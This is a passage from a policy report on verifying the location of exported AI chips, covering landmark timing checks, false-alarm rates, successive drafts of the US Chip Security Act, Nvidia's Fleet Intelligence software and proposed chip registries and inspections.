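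This is a good result for 24 chips, but the same 98.5% accuracy would mean 60 wrong identifications among the 4,000 chips in the Johor cluster. Accuracy there could be even lower, because finding the closest match is harder among thousands of GPUs than among 24. A location check could avoid that search by comparing the reply only with the expected chip's record. The verifier would then need a rule for how close a match must be, and Tee and Happel do not report error rates for such a rule. They also leave open whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether someone could imitate a GPU's fingerprint without having the GPU.

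Speed is another obstacle, because each fingerprint run took about 2.9 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as the 3 ms round trip from Singapore. A 1% variation in running time would create 29 ms of uncertainty, enough to hide a round trip to Shenzhen through fibre. Tee and Happel add that the holder must not be able to shorten the running time, for example by overclocking the GPU. Running the fingerprint separately, with no time limit, would identify the GPU but not tie it to a place. Fingerprints therefore can't yet replace keys in a location check, though they might eventually protect against stolen keys.

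### Landmarks that report false times

Someone who takes over a landmark can make it report a reply time that is too short, which a chip's holder cannot do with a landmark that hasn't been compromised. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Mistakes can have a similar effect, and Alpay and Alpay had to discard one landmark because it was wrongly registered.

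*BFT-PoLoc* offers a defence that comes from blockchains, whose participants often have no reason to trust one another. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may misbehave in any way, including by colluding with others. The method tests a claimed location despite a limited share of Byzantine landmarks:

1. Each landmark exchanges signed messages with the host and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
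2. The verifier converts each time into a maximum distance from that landmark.
3. For every compass direction from the claimed location, the verifier calculates how far away the host could be according to each landmark.
4. In each direction, the verifier discards the smallest results, in proportion to the share of landmarks that might be dishonest, and keeps the smallest of the rest.
5. The largest figure left in any direction is the uncertainty of the claim.

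The calculation in step 3 is:

R = √(D² − L² sin² a) − L cos a

D is the landmark's maximum distance from the host, L is the landmark's distance from the claimed location, and a is the angle between the chosen direction and the direction straight away from the landmark. If a landmark is 50 km from the claimed location and the reply time puts the host within 100 km of the landmark, the host could be up to 50 km from the claimed location in the direction away from the landmark, or up to 150 km from it in the direction of the landmark.

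Discarding the smallest circles removes the results that would help a smuggler most, but it can also remove honest ones. In Johor, the Singapore landmark gives a 100 km circle and the Kuala Lumpur landmark gives a 400 km circle. To allow for one dishonest landmark, the regulator would have to mostly ignore the Singapore result. That would leave roughly the 400 km circle, and the regulator would need a second landmark nearby to narrow it.

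In a test with 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was under 100 km for about 45% of honest hosts and under 1,000 km for about 95%. An uncertainty of 1,000 km is small enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not Seoul from China. The mathematics is also based on the assumption that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. A government trying to hide chips would presumably attack the landmarks closest to where it wanted the chips to appear, so the regulator would still have to protect those landmarks and spread them among several providers.

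### Chips that never answer

A chip that does not respond to a location check could be anywhere, and its holder can always stop it from responding by unplugging the network cable. A regulator can respond by asking for the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the holder 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Chips delivered within that short deadline are more likely to have already been in the country, and a missed deadline would lead to an investigation.

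Rajaraman and colleagues propose giving each chip a short-lived permission to compute, which the verifier renews after every successful check. A chip that stopped responding would soon stop working. An honest owner's chip would also stop if it had a bad connection, so the scheme depends on how often honest owners' chips fail the check.

### False alarms from a million chips

If 1 in 1,000 honest chips fails each monthly check, a million honest chips would cause 1,000 false alerts a month, or 12,000 a year. The real rate would depend heavily on the time limit. Brass and Aarne thought the vacuum bound might fail to clear more than half of honest chips. In that case, a million honest chips would cause over 500,000 false alerts a month.

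Whether 1,000 false alerts are tolerable depends on how many chips smugglers have actually diverted. The table supposes that a check catches 90% of diverted chips:

| Diverted chips in the million | Real alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Diversion does not seem rare. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If even a small fraction of those chips responded to landmarks, most alerts would be real. But many smuggled chips might never respond, and in a country with few smugglers, nearly every alert could be false.

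Repeating the check is the easiest way to reduce false alarms. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing readings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. If failures were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the monthly false alerts from 1,000 to one.

Rajaraman and colleagues use a more forgiving rule that flags a chip after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine. Completing 1,000 checks would take 83 years at one a month, or six weeks at one an hour. In their simulated data, the rule flagged all 20 chips that relayed replies over 100 km and none of the 20 honest chips, though 20 chips are far too few to confirm a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate. A stricter rule, which permanently disabled a chip after one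 failure, shut down 11 of the 20 honest chips.

Failures are also often correlated. A damaged cable in Johor could make all 4,000 chips fail the check, and they would fail again the next day. Repeating the check would not filter out these false alarms, as it would if failures were independent, although the operator might be able to explain all 4,000 alerts in one call.

Somebody still has to investigate the remaining alerts. If each of the 1,000 monthly alerts took one person a working day, the job would need about 50 full-time staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter or an independent auditor could do this, but the bureau does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up for its shortage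 of resources.

Investigators would therefore need to settle most alerts remotely, by repeating the measurement, tracing the route or asking the operator to explain. Avellar and Grunewald would follow up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also favours response-time checks with a few physical inspections, according to its *export controls* page. A visit can correct a false alarm that timing cannot resolve, though the Super Micro indictment suggests smugglers may stage what inspectors see.

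### One chip, near one place, at one moment

A reading from Johor is sound only if the chip replies promptly, the landmark is in its recorded position and reports the timing truthfully, and the key exists only inside the chip. If these conditions hold, a 3 ms reply shows that this particular chip was within a few hundred kilometres of Singapore when it signed the challenge.

A location reading covers one chip, so the other 3,999 in the cluster need their own. If 500 of them had gone to Shenzhen and the regulator checked 20 of the 4,000 at random, it would have about a 7% chance of missing all 500. Checking all 4,000 would avoid that risk, but would show only where the chips were at the time of the check.

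## What would the US chip-security bills require?

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another country under a US arms embargo. A timed reply to a landmark, an inspection or, for some companies, a signed statement would each count as a check. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include a version of it in the annual defence bill.

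### From House bill to defence bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R.3447, in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas had introduced a companion bill, S.1705, according to Huizenga's office. Huizenga's side redrafted the House text in July and prepared a version for the defence bill in August, but Congress passed neither bill that year.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Three months later, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a further revision to the House's next defence bill. A July newsletter reproduced in the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that senior senators had put the Act into their package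 of changes to the Senate's defence bill. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate text was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved.

Negotiators then had to merge the two. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that Congress could release the merged bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's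 June amendment, which is the most detailed guide to what the sponsors want.

Congress is considering two other bills alongside it. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and also addresses Chinese firms' remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act would require anyone to check on a chip after its export.

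### What a check would have to show

The main provisions changed considerably between versions:

| | May 2025 bills | July and August 2025 redrafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" | Whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" |
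| Deadline for checks | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional for Commerce to require |
| Record of each chip's location and end user | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Entry for the tenant or ultimate parent | None | None | None | None |

The change in the first row matters most for location checks. Suppose somebody moves one of the Johor chips to Bangkok without permission. Under the 2025 texts, the check would have to establish the chip's location, and a good one would reveal the move. Under the 2026 texts, the check only has to establish whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern, which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country Commerce adds. Thailand is not under an embargo, so the chip would pass the compulsory check even though the move could break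 US export rules.

Response-time measurement suits the narrower test well, because ruling out China can be done with fewer landmark servers and less precise location estimates than telling Johor from Singapore.

The sponsors also narrowed what the bill would investigate, as a marked-up draft from July 2025 shows (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The earlier text told Commerce to study ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of chips and unauthorised access to them. The redraft replaced this with studying ways to detect diversion. It also removed a study of workload verification, or checking what kind of computing a chip is doing. That study was the part of the bill most relevant to what a tenant does with a chip, though it would not have produced a working method by itself.

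Huizenga's June 2026 amendment would partly restore coverage of access. It would begin with a study of mechanisms that show whether somebody has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows the study covers only diversion to a destination of concern. If a Chinese company rented the Johor cluster over the internet, every chip in it would still pass.

### Which chips the bills cover

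All versions of the bills identify chips by their export classification, a code the US government gives to each type of controlled product. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips such as the H100, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The 2025 texts added related codes and any "substantially similar" product, so that a new code would not create a gap in coverage.

The June 2026 amendment excludes ordinary processors (CPUs), chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything that the maker does not design or market for data centres. The last exclusion would probably keep desktop graphics cards such as the RTX 5090 outside the Act, although people do run AI models on them. The amendment also imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States.

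The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that reached Johor before the rules took effect would therefore seem to need no check until its next transfer. This leaves out the many chips already abroad, including any that smugglers have moved to China.

### Inspections, statements and timed signals

The May 2025 bills left the choice of method almost entirely open. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the Senate text that the U.S. Congress published share a one-sentence definition, under which a "chip security mechanism" is any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or any physical one. From July 2025 the definition came with examples, and the June 2026 amendment lists four:

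1. Periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site.
2. Periodic statements from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for.
3. "Ping-based" location verification, in which a chip answers a trusted landmark using secure software or firmware.
4. Any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

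The Commerce Department would choose among these methods and could vary its choice by region and company. It might require timed checks in Malaysia, where diversion is more likely, but accept a statement from a large American cloud company with data centres in Germany. The bill would therefore not necessarily lead to location checks on every exported chip, because the department could rely on audits if it preferred them.

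An audit can collect better evidence than a timed signal, because an inspector can read serial numbers and ask to see contracts. But the text requires only an audit or inventory, and counting the machines in Johor would establish roughly the same thing as 4,000 timed replies. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random. A company that knows when an inspector is coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest that the objection is sound. Commerce could fix the problem in its regulations, since the definition does not rule out surprise visits.

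The statement option, which the bill calls an attestation, is a company's word, not a chip's cryptographic proof of identity. It counts only if Commerce finds that the American company or its subsidiary verifiably certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, operates them, supervises repairs and handles disposal. This is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires evidence about the operator. If the cloud firm in Johor were American, its statement would help to establish who ran the servers, but it could be truthful without mentioning the tenant.

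### A year or more before the first checks

The May 2025 bills gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks. The July redraft doubled the period to a year, and every later version has kept that limit. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would start a study on the day the bill became law and then work to a series of deadlines:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date if the president signed on 31 December 2026 |
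|---|---|---|
| Tell Congress which mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Publish proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Issue the final rule and require checks | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Report on possible improvements to the mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Require the improvements, if Commerce wants to | Two years after the study of improvements | 31 December 2030 |

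Commerce could move faster than these deadlines require. Rehman argues that it should, and assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them. Smuggling gives some reason for urgency, since the estimate Tavenner cites works out to more than 225,000 chips smuggled into China a year. The checks would catch only some of those chips, and only after the rule took effect.

The longer timetable also gives Commerce a chance to find out what works. The July and August 2025 drafts inconsistently allowed Commerce two years to study improvements but required a report on the results after one. The June 2026 amendment allows two years for both. More importantly, it adds the initial study and requires checks only "to the extent consistent with" that study's recommendations. The March text had required them "to the maximum extent practicable". A cautious Commerce Department could therefore recommend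 modest checks and would not have to impose stronger ones.

The bill also limits the first round of checks to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Timed replies from an H100 probably qualify, since developers have already demonstrated them. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel proposed probably do not, so they could be added only at the improvements stage.

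The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates the cost of the March text, allows for only 10 more full-time employees at BIS. They would cost an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. The estimate does not include following up failed checks, although 1,000 false alerts a month could keep about 50 people busy. It is therefore realistic only if alerts are rare or exporters do most of the investigating.

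### What companies would have to report

The 2025 texts would require a company with an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The requirement to report a different user could apply even if the chip had never moved. For example, the Singapore company might have had to file a report if it learned that a different firm had taken over the Johor cluster.

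The 2026 texts replace this with a duty to report whenever a check fails to rule out that a chip has gone to a destination of concern. Holders first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering also triggers a report. Commerce's final rule "includes" the reporting duty in the March text, as Rehman quotes it, but "may include" it in the June amendment.

The newer trigger is better in that it is harder to avoid. A company can avoid obtaining credible information by not asking questions, but it can less easily avoid noticing that a chip has stopped responding to a landmark. The reporting period would begin even if nobody knew where the chip was. However, the duty to report a change of user is gone, and it was the only reporting clause that directly addressed who was using the chips.

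### The optional record

After a chip leaves the country, all the versions would allow Commerce to verify its ownership and location, keep a record that includes its location and "current end-user", and demand the information needed to keep that record up to date. None would require Commerce to keep this record. Rehman thinks keeping it should be compulsory, because it would help with enforcement now and might help to verify an international treaty later.

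Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), the August discussion draft, leaves the scope of its record-keeping clause unsettled. A bracketed note reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The drafters were considering whether it should be a record of exports and transfers or of licences and applications. A record of licences would show only what someone planned to do with a chip, so following the chip afterwards would require a record of transfers.

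In the June 2026 amendment, the clause refers to the record of chips itself, which suggests the broader reading. The 2025 drafts required answers only from companies with a licence or other authorisation, but the amendment requires them from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. The Congressional Budget Office expected the information to be readily available and the cost to business to be below $214 million a year, the threshold at which it classes a mandate as expensive.

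In the Johor example, Commerce could question Nvidia, the distributor and the Singapore company. It could probably also question the Malaysian host, which guards the building, and the cloud firm, which oversees the machines. It is unclear whether it could question the tenant. Commerce would find it harder to enforce a demand for answers against a foreign company with no business in the United States, though BIS can cut such a company off from further chips.

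No version of the clause mentions a tenant, a tenant's customer or an ultimate parent. The required contents also omit the legal owner, although Commerce may verify ownership separately. Which company is recorded therefore depends on the term "end-user", which the June amendment does not define. Commerce might enter the cloud firm as the end-user, because it received the chips and operates them, or the Malaysian subsidiary, because it runs programs on them. Commerce could add a field for the parent through regulations, but the bill would not require this.

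### The limits on kill switches and hardware

Since July 2025, the drafts have included language meant to reassure buyers that a location check would not become a way to control chips remotely. The June 2026 amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let somebody disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area.

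Read literally, this clause means only that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than the ban people often describe. Another clause in the same list preserves Commerce's powers under other laws. If Commerce believed those laws already allowed it to demand a kill switch, the Act would not obviously stop it.

Because of the same list, the Act cannot be read as ordering Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip. This keeps costs down and makes it easier to cover existing designs such as the H100, which would need only new software or firmware. It also means the Act would not direct Commerce towards some of the stronger defences against a cheating holder, such as the 5G radio that Rajaraman and colleagues simulated.

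Commerce could waive any of the requirements if foreign chips not covered by the Act became a serious competitive problem. It would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, conclude that its existing export powers had not solved the problem, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft would have required only seven days' notice.

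### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress was redrafting the bill, Nvidia developed its own monitoring software. In December 2025 it announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional tool for companies that run large numbers of GPUs. A program on each server collects readings from the GPUs, including how busy they are, how much power they draw, which software they run and what errors occur. It sends these to an online service that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can see all its GPUs grouped by site. Nvidia described the program as read-only, meaning it cannot change how a GPU works, and planned to publish the source code so that customers could inspect it.

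The software can also estimate a GPU's location by timing its replies to Nvidia's servers, which act as the landmarks. But most of its functions are for ordinary maintenance, such as showing an operator with 4,000 GPUs which ones are overheating or sitting idle. These functions give honest companies a reason to install the software that they wouldn't have if it only tracked location.

When the program launched, the operator could decline to install it or could remove it later. Such a system is useful for an honest company that wants to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not join.

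Nvidia changed the terms on 30 November 2026. Faisal reports that it will require neocloud customers outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, like the firm in Johor. The readings still go to Nvidia, but the audits give US officials a way to use them.

Operators could still switch the program off despite the requirement, because it runs on machines they control. Doing so would presumably break Nvidia's terms, and Nvidia would see that the GPUs had stopped reporting. Nvidia's main leverage is that a neocloud will want more chips and technical support. This gives it strong leverage over a growing business but very little over a shell company that intends to buy one shipment and disappear.

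Nvidia's new policy is also narrower than the bill. It covers neoclouds, whereas the bill would apply to exports to any customer. The policy cannot cover AMD's chips, and a buyer who obtained Nvidia servers through several resellers might never have agreed to Nvidia's terms. However, Nvidia can apply its policy without waiting for a final rule in December 2027.

For the Johor cluster, Fleet Intelligence would show Nvidia that the cloud firm had 4,000 GPUs near Singapore and how heavily they were being used. If 500 of them stopped reporting, Nvidia could ask why. Fleet Intelligence would be more informative than an occasional location check, since a steady record of activity makes it harder to remove a chip unnoticed. But Nvidia could not identify the tenant from power and temperature readings, which would look much the same whether the cluster was running at full load for a Japanese or a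 Chinese parent company.

Fleet Intelligence could plausibly satisfy the bill's third option if Commerce accepted Nvidia's servers as "trusted" landmarks. Commerce would then be relying on the chips' seller instead of their holder. Nvidia has the records needed to check its chips' signatures, but it also profits from chip sales, so Commerce would have good reason to audit the landmarks as well as the chips.

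### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip makers, objects that the bill would require mechanisms that are still untested. If a mandatory check failed often, honest customers would have to prove that their chips were where they should be, and some might buy from another country instead.

Nvidia seems to have been more favourable in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who leads the bill with Huizenga, has said that Nvidia told him the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. MIT Technology Review published his account in November 2026, and Newsroom America summarised it. The account is one side's report of a private conversation, and "doable" could mean anything from a working demonstration to a system that can withstand a determined smuggler. But Nvidia later required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence,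 which makes Foster's account easier to believe, since a company would be unlikely to require software it thought unworkable.

Foster and the industry association can both be right. The H100 prototype and Alpay and Alpay's tests show that timing can work, but neither involved a large fleet with uncooperative holders. The industry's objection is therefore stronger against a rule that punishes every failed check than against one that uses failures to prioritize investigations.

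The sponsors revised the bill to answer part of the objection. The revised bill would require the Commerce Department to consult chip companies and independent experts, estimate costs, and limit the first rule to techniques that already work. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would extend the best existing security practices and had benefited from industry feedback and the Trump administration's technical advice. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill carried out the location-verification proposal in the administration's AI Action Plan.

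Supporters also present the checks as a way to sell more chips. FDD Action, which campaigned for the bill before the March vote, describes the mechanisms in its *Action Alert* (2026) as a means of detecting and preventing smuggling. The 2025 drafts went further and predicted that better detection would allow larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. They directed Commerce to consider quicker licences for chips with improved mechanisms. The June 2026 amendment is milder and would have Commerce recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. A Malaysian buyer might accept some monitoring in return for a reliable supply, particularly now that the November rule requires a licence for many shipments to Malaysia.

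The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the subject in a televised hearing on 3 December 2026. Faisal reports that Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. This strengthens the case for some kind of check but does not show which kind works. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wanted every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", which is a fair description of what the 2026 texts aim for.

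### The dispute over backdoors

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mechanism meant to catch smugglers could become a backdoor, a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The same chips go into American military, government and business systems, so a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where those chips were or disable them. The center pointed to a study that the Senate bill would order on ways to modify the function of illicitly acquired chips.

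The July 2025 redraft removed that study from the House bill, and the June 2026 amendment requires nothing of chips in the United States. The amendment also says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. These changes remove much, but not all, of the original concern. A chip maker might find it simpler to put the same firmware on every chip it sells, and a flaw in the mechanism would then still reach American data centres. The word "meaningfully", which was not in the 2025 drafts, also allows some added risk.

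China raised similar fears soon after the first bills appeared. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs should not have backdoors or kill switches. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's tracking feature.

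Beijing publicly called the measures a threat to global supply chains when the three chip bills moved towards inclusion in the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A location check needs very little access to the chip. Signing and returning a challenge does not require a command that could stop the chip or read a customer's data. Buyers could confirm part of this if the program on the server were open source. Nvidia's firmware inside the GPU, which the company can update, would be harder to inspect. A buyer who distrusts the US government has to trust that firmware whether or not the Act passes.

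Reber's distinction is harder to maintain now that Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence for some customers. The program may be the same as what Nvidia offered in 2025, and still unable to change how a GPU works, but a neocloud in Johor can no longer refuse it and remain in good standing with Nvidia. The program isn't a backdoor, because the customer knows it is there, but the requirement means a foreign government has to consider what else Washington might one day ask Nvidia to add.

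## What would a chip registry record, and how would it be kept accurate?

To use location checks, a regulator needs to know which chips to check and where each one should be. BIS has no reliable way of knowing this for exported AI chips, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of chips but doesn't specify most of what the record would contain. Researchers have proposed more detailed registries, some for the United States to run and others for an international agreement.

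### Who would report what

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a chip-owner directory to support inspections of large training runs. An international group of governments would follow each chip from the factory to its final owner, then record the chip's unique ID with the owner's name. Inspectors could then pick chips at random from everything a company owns, so the company could not hide chips by leaving them off its own list.

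Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald designed a registry for BIS in their CNAS paper. BIS could collect the first entries by making reporting a condition of export licences that it would normally grant. Owners would then report whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. BIS already requires reports after shipments of some high-performance computers.

Grunewald and Fist later drafted legal text for a leaner version in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Whoever owned the chips before a transfer would send BIS a spreadsheet with one line per item. They would have to report changes of owner or location that involve a foreign company or place once those changes exceed 100 items in three months. The draft covers computers that contain AI chips, so if BIS counted an eight-chip server as one item, an owner could move 800 chips every three months without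 reporting them.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a BIS registry of serial numbers and owners, mainly so that the bureau can choose chips at random and ask to see them. They would like it to include re-exports from third countries but doubt that every foreign government would cooperate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agreement among a group of countries to sell the best chips only to countries that meet shared safety standards. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

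Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would require each government to register every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s. The required fields do not include the owner, presumably because the treaty would limit what anyone can train, regardless of who owns the chips.

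| Design | Identifier and other fields | Who reports | Deadline | Who may read it | If a chip is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Unique ID; owner | Companies in the supply chain, then owners | None given | Inspectors; other access left open | Last holder answers for losses before delivery; large later losses lead to an investigation |
| CNAS, 2023 | Chip ID; owner | Exporters, then owners | None given | BIS | Investigation of current and past owners, site checks, possibly a temporary export ban |
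| CNAS, 2025 | Serial number; model, export code, whether lost, new owner, owner or operator of the new site, dates | Owner before the transfer | End of the following month | BIS | Owner declares the loss; failing to report breaks export rules |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Serial number; owner | Left open | None given | BIS, perhaps approved auditors | Investigation or site audit |
| Belfield | Unique ID; owner and transfers | Makers, sellers and resellers | None given | Left open | Latest holder is responsible |
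| Scher and colleagues | Serial number or other ID where available; location, type, quantity, network links | Governments | First list in 120 days, updates every 90 days, 14 days' notice of transfers | The treaty's technical body, which shares information with members | Inspection at another country's request; sanctions for persistent violations |

None of the designs provides for public access, so the host of the building in Johor could not look up who owned the chips inside it.

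### One chip from factory to scrap

A registry's count of chips is most reliable when the chips are first made. Shavit notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better, and suggests that cameras could monitor their key machines. But at that stage a chip is one of many on a silicon wafer and may not have a registry entry yet. Other companies then cut up the wafer and package the chips. A chip that went missing along the way might never be registered, so Shavit would track the wafers too.

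A server builder then installs the chip in a machine with its own serial number. If the registry lists only the machine, its entry becomes wrong when a technician replaces a faulty chip, even though nobody has sold anything. A registry of individual chips avoids this but needs eight entries for an eight-chip server.

The server may then pass through a distributor and several resellers, and if one sale goes unreported, the registry will list a company that no longer has the chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors but a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. Belfield's six-company version could lose track of a chip after its first sale. Nvidia would report selling the chip to a server builder such as Super Micro, but Super Micro, which is not one of the six, would not have to report the next sale.

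Reports can also be honest but late. Under the 2025 CNAS draft, a reseller that sold the chip to the Singapore company on 1 March would have 60 days, until 30 April, to tell BIS. Until it did, BIS might ask the wrong company for the chip. Scher and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring approval before a transfer, but every buyer would then have to wait for an official's approval.

Once the chip is running in Johor, its entry can go out of date if the cloud firm moves it to another building. The CNAS draft counts this as a change of location even if the same company owns both buildings. The entry also needs to change when the chip breaks. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of chips fail each year, which would mean 200 a year in the Johor cluster. Avellar and Grunewald's later figure implies 18. The failure rate matters because a smuggler can report working chips as broken and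 sell them. Fifty false reports would stand out among 18 real failures but might go unnoticed among 200.

A chip's last registry entry should record its destruction. The American proposals rely mainly on the owner's report as evidence of this. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until officials had supervised its destruction and issued a certificate, and they would ban the sale of its parts without permission.

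### What exporters and data centres already record

The United States already collects some of this information. Before a shipment leaves the country, the exporter or its freight company files its details electronically and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public cannot. Licence applications also list quantities and end users.

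Avellar and Grunewald point out that these export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a data centre holds today. If exporters sent 4,000 chips to Johor and someone then took 500 to Shenzhen, the filings would still show 4,000. A sale between two Malaysian companies would not produce a new filing, because nothing would leave the United States.

BIS also requires exporters to keep business records, but only data centres approved in advance under its Data Center Validated End User programme must keep an inventory. They must also report to BIS twice a year. This is fairly close to a registry, but it covers only companies that sought approval, and an entry could be six months old before BIS receives the next report.

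An auditor can connect these records by tracing a sample of chips through their invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents, and they think it would work mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, makes the broader criticism that export controls depend on detecting diversion after a sale but do not themselves provide a way to detect it.

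### Inspections and return requests

The most direct way to verify a registry entry is to visit the site and compare the entry with the chip. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends the inspector its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. The inspector then picks chips at random, reads their serial numbers, checks that the equipment works and photographs it. Since smugglers can forge labels, a stronger version would also authenticate each selected chip using its secret key.

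A list of chips makes an inspector's visit much more useful, but an inspector without one can still notice that a building is too small for the thousands of chips that should be in it.

Video inspections are cheaper than site visits. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, or an employee can carry a camera where the auditor directs. The main danger is that the video is prerecorded or AI-generated and shows a data centre that does not exist. The auditor can make this harder by asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Each fixed camera can carry a digital certificate that identifies it, and can be placed in view of another camera so that tampering is recorded. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as medium in effectiveness and site visits as high.

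They also give a high rating to short-notice return requests. CNAS would run these every two weeks:

1. BIS draws random IDs from the registry and notifies the owners.
2. Each owner sends the chip to a nearby US government office. If another company has the chip, as in Johor, the owner must arrange this with that company.
3. Staff compare the ID with the registry, look for tampering and check from the package receipt where the chip came from.
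4. They send the chip back within a day or two. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

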